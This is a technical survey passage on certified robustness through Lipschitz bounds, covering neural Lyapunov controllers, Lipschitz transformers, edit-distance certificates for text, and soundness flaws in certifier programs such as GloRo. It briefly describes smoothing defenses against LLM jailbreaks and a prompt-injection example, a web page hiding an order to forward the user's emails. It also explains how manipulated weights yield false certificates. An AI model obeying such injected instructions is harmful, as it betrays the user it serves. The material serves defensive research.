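for every state in the set and every allowed w, where s is a chosen function that never exceeds a number ν. It also checks that the disturbed next state stays in the box. The system then cannot leave {V ≤ ρ} as long as ν/κ ≤ ρ. If w is added to the next state, choosing s(w) = 2·‖w‖₂ with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 0.05 gives ν = 0.1 and ν/κ = 1, as in the example. The verifier may be able to prove the inequality for a smaller s, because it can use the way w enters the physics. The cost is an extra dimension for every coordinate of w.

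### When the model is wrong

All these proofs concern a model of the machine. If the true next state differs from the predicted one by at most δ, the model error acts like a disturbance of size δ, and the same calculation applies. That calculation requires the largest error anywhere in the region, but fitting a model to data usually gives only an average error.

Dai and colleagues tested their controllers on the original equations of motion instead of the networks that approximate them. For the pendulum, V still decreased along every simulated path. For the 12-coordinate quadrotor, the model's mean squared error was about 100 times as large as in the other examples, and V sometimes increased, violating the Lyapunov condition, although the quadrotor always reached its target. For the planar quadrotor, their controller brought it to the target in 9,996 of 10,000 simulated runs, compared with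 8,078 for a standard linear controller.

When a system's equations are unknown, the model has to come from data. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) trains one network to imitate the system, then learns a controller and a Lyapunov function, which a solver like dReal checks. It also gives theoretical conditions for the unknown system to be stable. Harting and colleagues note that a model trained on data from a stable system may itself be unstable, so a good fit is not enough.

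In *Adversarially Robust Neural Lyapunov Control*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues train a controller directly against model errors. A second network learns to destabilize the system by varying quantities such as a pendulum's mass, length or friction, while the controller learns to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions despite these changes. In five simulated tasks, this controller stabilized the system faster and coped better with changed parameters. Like adversarial training of classifiers, the method only approximates the worst case.

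Dai, Yang, Shi, Li and their colleagues all tested their controllers in simulation, so their results do not show how well the certificates hold on hardware, which has delays and worn parts. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way*, Yang and colleagues plan to extend their guarantees to disturbances such as a gust hitting a drone.

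### Sensor errors and Lipschitz-bounded policies

Most of these controllers receive the exact state. Yang and colleagues also certified controllers that receive only part of it, such as a pendulum's angle without its velocity, while an observer estimates the rest. At each step, the observer predicts the next state from the model, and a network corrects the prediction using the difference between the expected and actual measurements. The verifier treats the estimation error as part of the state, which doubles the number of coordinates. The quadrotor with lidar has four coordinates for its motion and four for the error. Even Shi and colleagues' certified region covers only about 0.1% of the quadrotor's box.

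This guarantee covers a wrong initial estimate but not noise in the measurements. A bound on the controller's Lipschitz constant can cover noise. If the constant is at most K, a sensor error of size η changes the action by at most K·η. Suppose the next state moves by at most 0.1 times the change in the action. With K = 5, a sensor error of 0.1 then changes the action by at most 0.5 and the next state by at most 0.05, which the certificate in the example above allows. Without a known K, a controller that satisfies every Lyapunov condition for exact readings might choose a very different action when a reading is slightly wrong.

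Designs such as the Sandwich layer fix the Lipschitz bound K before training. Yang and colleagues lower K only indirectly, by penalizing large weights to make verification easier.

A smaller K does not always make the system more robust. Consider the unstable system x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + 0.1·u(t) with the policy u = −K·(x + η), where η is a constant sensor error. For K between 1 and 21, the state settles at a distance of K·|η|/(K − 1) from the target. The distance is 1.25·|η| for K = 5 but 11·|η| for K = 1.1. The policy with K = 1.1 reacts less to each wrong reading, but it also corrects deviations more slowly, so the errors build up. With K below 1, no policy can stabilize this system, even with perfect sensors.

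## Lipschitz bounds for transformers

Nearly all current language models and many image classifiers are transformers, but few certificates exist for them. Their central component, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the product bound doesn't apply to it. LipNeXt avoids this problem by leaving attention out.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. An attention layer replaces every token with a weighted average of all the tokens, multiplied by a learned matrix V. For tokens x₁, …, xₙ, output i is

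V · Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ·xⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢᵀAxⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢᵀAxₖ)

and A is a second learned matrix. Real networks run several of these "heads" side by side.

After training, an ordinary layer multiplies its input by fixed weights. In attention, the input also determines the weights P that multiply it, so a change in one token can have an effect proportional to the size of the others. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, turned this observation into a proof. Let the tokens be single numbers, with V = 1 and A = a. If token i is 0, all its scores are 0, and its output is the plain average of the tokens. The derivative of that output with respect to token i is

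1/n + a · (variance of the tokens),

and the variance has no upper limit.

With a = 1 and the two tokens 0 and s, the derivative is 1/2 + s²/4. For s = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 moves its output from 5 to 7.3, which is 23 times the change in the input. For s = 100, moving the token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 50 to 73.1, which is 2,300 times the change in the input.

### What bounded inputs allow

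If no token is longer than some R, attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that in the ℓ2 norm it is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²·R⁴·(4n + 1) + n),

so it grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens n. The growth has a simple cause. If every token gives nearly all its weight to the same one, moving that token by δ moves all n outputs by about δ, a total ℓ2 change of √n·δ. Castin and colleagues also proved a lower bound that grows as √n for all realistic lengths, so no better proof can remove this dependence.

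The bound is large in practice. In one layer of BERT, an early language model, token vectors typically had a length of about 15.5. With R set to this length and ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, the bound for a single layer is about 8,300 for 100 tokens and 83,000 for 10,000 tokens. A second bound does not depend on the number of tokens n, but it grows exponentially in R² and is about 10²¹¹ for the same values.

Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant of BERT's attention on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland*. It grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, compared with √n on tokens constructed to make the constant as large as possible. In a trained GPT-2, growth on real text could exceed √n, apparently because the token vectors in longer passages also had larger norms.

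### Layer normalization

Transformers already limit the length of the tokens that enter attention through layer normalization, which subtracts from each token the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. But the division can amplify a perturbation without limit. The token (5.001, 4.999) has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.001, so it normalizes to (1, −1). Swapping the token's coordinates changes the normalized output to (−1, 1), which moves the output 1,000 times as far as the input. Brau and colleagues also describe how the gain diverges as the variation within a token vanishes.

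Software usually adds a small constant ε (unrelated to the perturbation budget) to the variance before taking the square root. The gain in the example is then at most 1/√ε, or about 316 for the common setting of 10⁻⁵. Kim and colleagues derive a general ℓ∞ bound, which they call loose. For tokens with 768 coordinates, as in BERT, it is about 243,000. Twenty-four normalization layers with a gain of 316 each would multiply a product bound by 10⁶⁰. Normalization keeps attention's inputs bounded but makes the bound for the whole network too large to be useful.

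### Redesigned attention

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product in the scores with a negative squared distance, so a token gives most of its weight to tokens near it. With the tokens 0 and s, the distant token gets almost no weight, and the derivative, which grew as s²/4 under the dot product, never exceeds about 1.3. The proof requires the network to use the same matrix for both tokens when comparing them, whereas standard attention has separate "query" and "key" matrices. The resulting ℓ∞ bound grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens n. If all matrix norms are 1 and tokens are single numbers, the bound is 11.5 for 100 tokens and 18.7 for 1,000. The ℓ2 bound has an extra factor of √n.

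This change has little effect on accuracy. When trained with a fixed learning rate to predict English text one character at a time, the best standard transformer had a test loss of 1.017 and the best distance-based one had 1.008. Dividing each attention layer by its bound, which makes the layer 1-Lipschitz, gave a loss of 1.029 and required 16 layers instead of 8. Kim and colleagues wanted layers that a program can invert, and did not test robustness.

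*LipsFormer* (2023) replaces several parts of an image transformer at once. Attention scores use the cosine of the angle between tokens, with a small constant that prevents division by zero. Normalization subtracts the mean but does not divide by the spread. Each residual connection computes x + α·f(x), with α equal to 1 over the number of blocks. If no block has a Lipschitz constant above κ, then the whole network's constant is at most

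(1 + κ/N)^N ≤ e^κ

for N blocks, however many there are. With κ = 2 this is 7.4, but with κ = 300 it is about 10¹³⁰. Nothing in LipsFormer's training keeps κ small. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, add that the official program may set the small constant in the attention scores to zero, in which case no bound holds.

The more recent *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), which Furuya presented at ICML, applies the idea behind the convex-potential layer to attention. Attention moves a token by a gradient descent step on a convex function defined by the other tokens. The step size η is at most 2 divided by the largest value of ‖Ay‖² over all allowed tokens y. In the two-token example, this multiplies the slope s²/4 by at most 2/s², giving at most 1/2. The map is 1-Lipschitz in the token when the context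 is fixed. An attacker can usually change the context too, so a certificate must also bound the effect of that change. The main theorem shows that such transformers can approximate any function that is 1-Lipschitz in the token and in the context separately, but not that training finds a good approximation.

### Transformers trained under weight limits

Newhouse and colleagues enforce a Lipschitz bound while training transformers on language. They remove layer normalization, replace each residual sum with a weighted average, and divide attention scores by the dimension d instead of its square root. After every training step, they shrink any weight matrix whose norm exceeds a chosen cap. This works best with Muon, an optimizer whose steps have a known spectral norm, which makes it possible to calculate how much shrinking each step requires.

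To compute the bound, one first limits how large the tokens can become at each layer, because attention's Lipschitz constant depends on their size, and then combines the layers' constants. Distance is the root mean square of the coordinate changes in the token that changes most.

The table gives the accuracy of predicting the next character (Shakespeare) or the next token (internet text). The two tasks are not comparable.

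| Training text | Weights | Cap on weight norms | Proved bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 2M | about 2 | below 2 | 60% |
| Internet | 145M | 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Internet | 145M | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% |
| Internet | 145M | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Internet | 145M | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% |
| Internet | 145M | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Internet, ordinary transformer | 145M | none | none | 39.4% |

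The three networks with a cap of 8 differ in how the program enforces it. The network that matched the ordinary transformer also needed four times as much training text.

A rough calculation gives a number similar in size to the figure of 10²⁶⁴. With a cap of 16, the attention and feedforward parts of a block can each make tokens about 10 times as large in the worst case, so the whole block can make them about 100 times as large. Attention's Lipschitz constant grows with the square of token size, so it can increase about 10⁴ times from one block to the next. Multiplying these constants over the 12 blocks of the smallest GPT-2 gives a number with a few hundred digits.

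Such a bound is too large to certify any useful robustness. Even a margin of 100 would give a radius below 10⁻²⁶², while replacing one token with another typically changes its vector by an amount of order 1. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 1 + 10⁻²⁶² rounds to 1.

The true Lipschitz constant is probably far smaller. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer, so activations on real text stay far below the worst case. Newhouse and colleagues leave tighter methods such as LipSDP to future work. They tested robustness only on small image classifiers without attention. Two of these had 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the one with a bound of 15 lost accuracy more slowly under attack than the one with a bound of 7,619. They report no margins or certified radii for the language models, so it is unknown what the bound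 of 10 would certify.

### Counting edits instead of measuring length

Even a small Lipschitz bound would not suit text. It limits the effect of slightly changing a token's vector, but an attacker who types a message can only change whole characters or tokens, and most nearby vectors don't correspond to any text. Inserting a letter also shifts everything after it, so the original and edited texts differ at nearly every later position.

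The Levenshtein distance avoids both problems. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built the first classifiers with a Lipschitz constant in this distance.

The network of Abad Rocamora and colleagues assigns each character a vector of 150 numbers, applies one convolution with a ReLU, adds up the results over all positions, and computes class scores from the sum. Because the results are added, a shift in position does not change the scores. The Levenshtein distance has no meaning for the sequences of real vectors inside the network, so they use a generalization called the ERP distance. Replacing one vector with another adds the distance between the two vectors to the total, and inserting or deleting a vector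 adds its length.

Each layer then has a simple Lipschitz constant. For the character vectors, it is the larger of the greatest vector length and the greatest distance between two vectors. For a convolution that spans q positions, it is the sum of the norms of its q weight matrices, because each character affects q outputs. Dividing every layer by its constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz. One edit can then reduce the gap between two classes by at most 1, so a margin of 2.7 certifies robustness to two edits.

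The experiments used four datasets, with 1,000 test texts each except Fake-News, which had 50. The method works with several norms for the vectors. The table gives percentages for the norm that certified the most texts at one edit.

| Dataset | Clean | Certified, 1 edit | Attack, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Attack, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 38.8 | 62.2 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
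| SST-2 (film opinions) | 69.7 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 75.3 | 79.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6 | 31.4 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 59.8 |

For a single edit, a program can try every possibility, up to about 86,000 per text on AG-News. This takes 29 seconds and gives the exact robust accuracy, 62.1%, so the Lipschitz certificate fails to certify more than a third of the robust texts. But the certificate takes under 0.01 seconds to compute and also covers two edits, for which trying every possibility takes too long.

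The constraint lowers clean accuracy considerably. On SST-2, the same architecture reached 86% to 89% accuracy without it, though no texts were certified. Always guessing the more common class gives about 56%.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues list what prevents their method from extending to transformers. Attention has no Lipschitz constant, and the known fixes for this apply to ordinary norms. The tokenizer, which groups characters into tokens, is another obstacle because one typo can split a word into several different tokens. Transformers that read single characters avoid the tokenizer but do poorly on some classification tasks.

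### Large language models

As of late 2026, no published Lipschitz certificate covers a large language model. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certifying robustness.

The guarantees that exist for language models come from smoothing. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model do what its training taught it to refuse. The method runs the model on many copies of a prompt, each with random parts removed, and certifies the combined result against a limited number of changed tokens. For example, if each copy kept 20 of 100 tokens, an attacker who changed one token would affect 20% of the copies, so a refusal that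 won more than 70% of the votes would keep its majority. Changing three tokens would affect 49% of the copies. Changing 20 would affect 99%, so even a unanimous refusal could not be certified.

In experiments separate from the certificate, Cheng and colleagues report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3, an open language model, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers another guarantee of this type, which applies to any model, even one whose weights are secret. Neither method bounds the Lipschitz constant of the language model itself.

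A useful Lipschitz certificate for a language model would need a distance that reflects meaning, and edit distance does not. "Safe" and "unsafe" are only two character edits apart, but a model should treat them differently, while two sentences with the same meaning may have almost no words in common. A distance computed by another neural network might track meaning better, but an attacker could then look for texts that fool that network.

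Hostile instructions are even harder to defend against with Lipschitz bounds. A request hidden in a web page, such as an order to forward the user's emails, can be a paragraph long, so it lies far outside any small radius around the original input. The model may also interpret the request correctly and fail by following instructions from someone it should ignore. A bound on sensitivity to input changes doesn't specify whose instructions the model should follow.

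A classifier has one margin per input, but a language model has one for every token it generates, and these are often small because the model is choosing between near-equal alternatives such as "big" and "large". A certificate that the whole answer stays the same would be limited by the smallest of these margins. Certifying a single decision, such as whether the model refuses, would be more practical if one could also bound the Lipschitz constant of the network that makes it.

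## Certifying programs that return false guarantees

The theorems behind certificates assume exact real arithmetic, but programs usually compute the certificates with rounded numbers. A certifying program is sound if every input it declares robust is in fact robust. A program that applies a correct theorem can still be unsound, for example if it underestimates the Lipschitz constant or ignores rounding. Researchers found several such errors in the program for GloRo, the training method that adds an artificial class.

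### How GloRo certifies an input

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call the extra class ⊥. It stands for "cannot certify". Let j be the predicted class, and let Kᵢⱼ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the gap between the scores yᵢ and yⱼ. The score of the extra class is

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + ε·Kᵢⱼ over all classes i other than j.

If yⱼ is larger than y⊥, no perturbation of size ε can make another class score higher than class j. For example, let the scores be 3.0, 2.2 and 1.0, with K = 2 for the second class and K = 4 for the third. At ε = 0.3, adding εK to the second and third scores gives 2.8 and 2.2, so y⊥ is 2.8 and the first class still has the highest score. At ε = 0.5, y⊥ is 3.2, so ⊥ has the highest score and the program issues no certificate.

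To get Kᵢⱼ, the program multiplies the product bound for all layers except the last by the length of the difference between rows i and j of the last weight matrix. It does this only once per network, and every certificate depends on the spectral norms being right. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images then took Leino and colleagues 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomized smoothing.

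### Why power iteration gives a norm that is too small

GloRo estimates the spectral norm of each matrix M by power iteration. It starts with a random vector v, then repeatedly multiplies v by MᵀM and rescales the result to length 1. Each step turns v further toward the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is ‖Mv‖/‖v‖.

The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is the largest value of ‖Wv‖₂/‖v‖₂ over all nonzero vectors v. Power iteration estimates the norm by computing this ratio for successive vectors, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. Stopping early gives a norm that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

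Suppose M leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.9, so that its spectral norm is 1. Starting from v = (0.1, 1), the first estimate is

√(0.1² + 0.9²) / √(0.1² + 1²) = 0.901,

which makes the radius 11% too large. The second estimate is 0.902. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.1% would stop there, although the true norm is still 11% higher. After ten steps the estimate is 0.942, and after twenty it is 0.998. If eight layers all had the first error, the radius would be 2.3 times too large.

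Leino and colleagues run only a few steps of power iteration at a time during training, continuing from the previous vector, and acknowledge that the result may not be an upper bound. They require the program to run power iteration to convergence before it certifies anything. This makes the error small, but the estimate is still not a proven upper bound.

### Gram iteration bounds the norm from above

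Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, avoid the problem by multiplying the matrix by itself instead of by a vector. Starting from M₀ = M, they compute

Mₖ₊₁ = MₖᵀMₖ.

Each step squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖F, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm. After k steps, therefore,

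‖M‖ ≤ ‖Mₖ‖F^(1/2ᵏ).

For the example matrix, the bound starts at 1.345 and falls to 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001 over four steps. Stopping early makes the certified radii too small, which is safe. The program must rescale the matrix at each step to keep its entries in range, then undo the rescaling at the end to keep the bound valid.

A step of Gram iteration takes much more computation than a step of power iteration because it multiplies two matrices. For convolutional layers, *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) gives another upper bound, which does not depend on image size.

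### Three flaws in the GloRo program

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways an attacker could exploit GloRo's program.

The most damaging flaw was in the rescaling step of power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to a vector's length before dividing by it. This hardly affects vectors of ordinary length, but it does affect the very short vectors that layers with tiny weights produce. If a layer consists of the single weight 10⁻⁵, multiplying by MᵀM shrinks a vector of length 1 to 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ then gives it a length of 0.09 instead of 1. The program's final estimate for this layer was 9.4 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low, and smaller weights can make the error much larger.

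To exploit the flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. In a ReLU network, these changes cancel, so the network's predictions and true Lipschitz constant stay the same. But the program's estimate of the second-to-last layer's norm became far too small.

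The program then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, enough to turn two black pixels white. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial perturbations within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. The network had misclassified only 155 of the 10,000 unperturbed test images, so its true robust accuracy was at most about 13%. The best network that Leino and colleagues had trained for this radius reached 62.8%. Someone could publish a manipulated network with a false robustness score, and anyone who checked it with GloRo's program would get the same score.

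The second flaw was that, when computing y⊥, the program left out every class with the same score as the predicted class, when it should have left out only the predicted class itself. If all scores were equal, no classes remained to compare, y⊥ became minus infinity, and the program certified the input at any radius. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can find one by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues confirmed this on networks for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10.

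The third flaw came from rounding. For a toy network with weights near 10⁻³⁸, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero and certified every input.

### A certifier with a computer-checked proof

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks a program against a mathematical specification. Their specification requires that whenever the program certifies an output at radius ε, every input within ε of the original input gets the same predicted class. The proof covers the code itself, so it rules out mistakes such as mishandling ties. It assumes a few standard facts about matrices without proving them in Dafny.

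The program uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. The fractions would grow longer at every step, so the program cuts each matrix entry to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. To compute √x, it repeatedly replaces a guess r with the average of r and x/r. The average of two positive numbers is never below the square root of their product, so every new guess is at least √x. The final bound is therefore never below the true Lipschitz constant. For the toy network with tiny weights, the verified program gave a Lipschitz bound of 7 × 10⁻¹², which is valid but far above the true constant.

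Tobler and colleagues compared the two programs on ordinary GloRo networks that nobody had manipulated. With the verified program, certified robust accuracy was 95.40% on MNIST, 79.54% on FashionMNIST and 35.95% on CIFAR-10. GloRo's figures were only 0.01, 0.03 and 0.22 percentage points higher. Any slack in the verified bounds would add to these differences, so GloRo's program overstated the results very little on these networks.

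The verified program takes about 8 milliseconds per output, but it first has to compute the norms, which took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. It also supports only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

### When the network itself rounds

Even this proof applies only to a network that computes with exact numbers. A real network usually runs in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, so rounding can change the result of each operation by up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its value. The rounded network has no finite Lipschitz constant, because rounding can send two inputs to different values however close together they are. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, turns 0.499 into 0 and 0.501 into 1, and any two inputs on either side of 0.5 in that range also end up 1 apart.

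Lipschitz certificates are conservative, but such small errors can still make them false. Murray, a co-author of the Dafny certifier, tested this on the same three networks. He started with test images, used an attack to cross the decision boundary, and searched near the boundary for false certificates. He collected 30 for each network, with radii between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic with 11 significant bits, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

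Murray then searched at the standard radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, starting from the certified test images. He found no false certificates for the ordinary 32-bit networks. Most test images have margins well above the minimum, and the rounding errors are tiny by comparison.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors large. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and changed the output biases to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect. But in 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so adding 0.30 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0.3125. These errors build up in the output layer's sums. The Lipschitz bounds do not depend on the biases, so computing them does not reveal the change.

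The altered network had 98.33% accuracy, and the verified certifier still certified 9,549 of its test images at radius 0.3. Murray found that 24 of these certificates were false. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on FashionMNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of all certificates. A better search might find more.

### Adding rounding to the certificate

Murray corrects the certificate by bounding how far the rounded network can depart from the exact one. Suppose that the computed margin over a rival class is m. Let E₁ bound the rounding error in this margin at the original input, and let E₂ bound it at every input within ε. The exact margin at the original input is then at least m − E₁. A perturbation lowers it by at most K·ε, where K is the Lipschitz bound for the gap between the two scores. Returning to the rounded network costs another E₂. The prediction is therefore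 safe if, for every rival,

m − K·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

For example, a margin of 0.60 with K·ε = 0.57 passes if both errors are at most 0.01, but fails if both are 0.02.

To find E₁ and E₂, the program follows the error from layer to layer. A layer with weight matrix W multiplies the incoming error by at most about ‖W‖ and adds new error of roughly

n·u·‖|W|‖·r.

Here n is the number of inputs to each neuron, u is the relative error of one operation, |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value, and r bounds the size of the incoming values. The altered networks contain values on the order of a million, which make r very large, and Murray's program certifies no images for these networks at the standard radii. It also rejects all the false certificates from his other searches. A separate check ensures that no number exceeds the largest value the format can hold.

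These bounds assume the worst case in every layer. Before releasing a network, one can tighten them by also running it in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring the actual error and the size of the values. The table gives accuracy in percent for 32-bit networks. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS contains particle physics measurements.

| Data | ε | Clean | Certified, exact arithmetic | Certified, with rounding | Certified, with 64-bit measurements |
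|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.25 | 89.1 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 83.1 | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 83.6 | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 71.9 | 62.7 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7 | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where the images are large relative to the perturbation. Taken as a vector, a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as the perturbation, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. Rounding error grows with the size of the values, while K·ε grows only with the perturbation, so on CIFAR-10 the average allowance for rounding is slightly larger than K·ε. The network's size does not explain the difference, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers. Many of the rejected certificates may still be true, because Murray's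 attacks at this radius found no false ones.

Certifying an input takes 2 to 8 milliseconds on a laptop, or 5 to 16 with the 64-bit measurements. Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on its rounding error, which cuts the time for the CIFAR-10 norms to 20 seconds.

Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theory, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. The theory also assumes a way of rounding that not all software follows. TensorFlow, for instance, replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero. Murray derives larger error terms for that case, but Rocq has not checked them.

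Other kinds of verifier also fail to account for rounding errors. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN assumes exact arithmetic both in the network and in its own calculations, so the Lyapunov certificates for neural controllers that rely on it do not cover these errors either.

### Large networks trained in low precision

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits, so a single rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. They do not analyze how this rounding affects LipNeXt's certificates.

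Rounding the weights is the easier problem. By a rough calculation, rounding a large orthogonal matrix to bfloat16 raises its spectral norm by about 0.2%. A 32-layer LipNeXt multiplies by two such matrices per layer. If the certificates came from weights rounded this way, the product bound would be about 1.14 instead of 1, and the stated radii could be up to 14% too large. Gram iteration on the final weights would measure this error, and dividing the radii by the resulting bound would correct it.

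Such an error would have a modest effect on the scores. Certified accuracy for the 64-million-weight LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 falls by 12 points as the radius grows from 36/255 to 72/255, so radii that are 14% too large would add roughly 1.7 points at 36/255. The ranking of networks is more sensitive, because LipNeXt leads BRONet by only 0.6 points at that size and radius, and an error of about 5% in LipNeXt's radii could explain that lead. There is no evidence that its radii are wrong by that much.

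Rounding errors that occur while the network runs are harder to account for. Murray's method is useful only if n·u, the number of inputs to a layer times the unit roundoff, is far below 1. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, n·u is 0.0001 in 32-bit arithmetic but 8 in bfloat16. His program certified nothing even in float16, which is more precise than bfloat16. Many processors reduce the error by multiplying 16-bit numbers but adding the products in 32 bits, and Murray leaves analyzing such hardware to future work. For now, a network trained in bfloat16 could run in 32-bit arithmetic when certificates are needed, although nobody has published a certificate that accounts for rounding in a network of LipNeXt's size.
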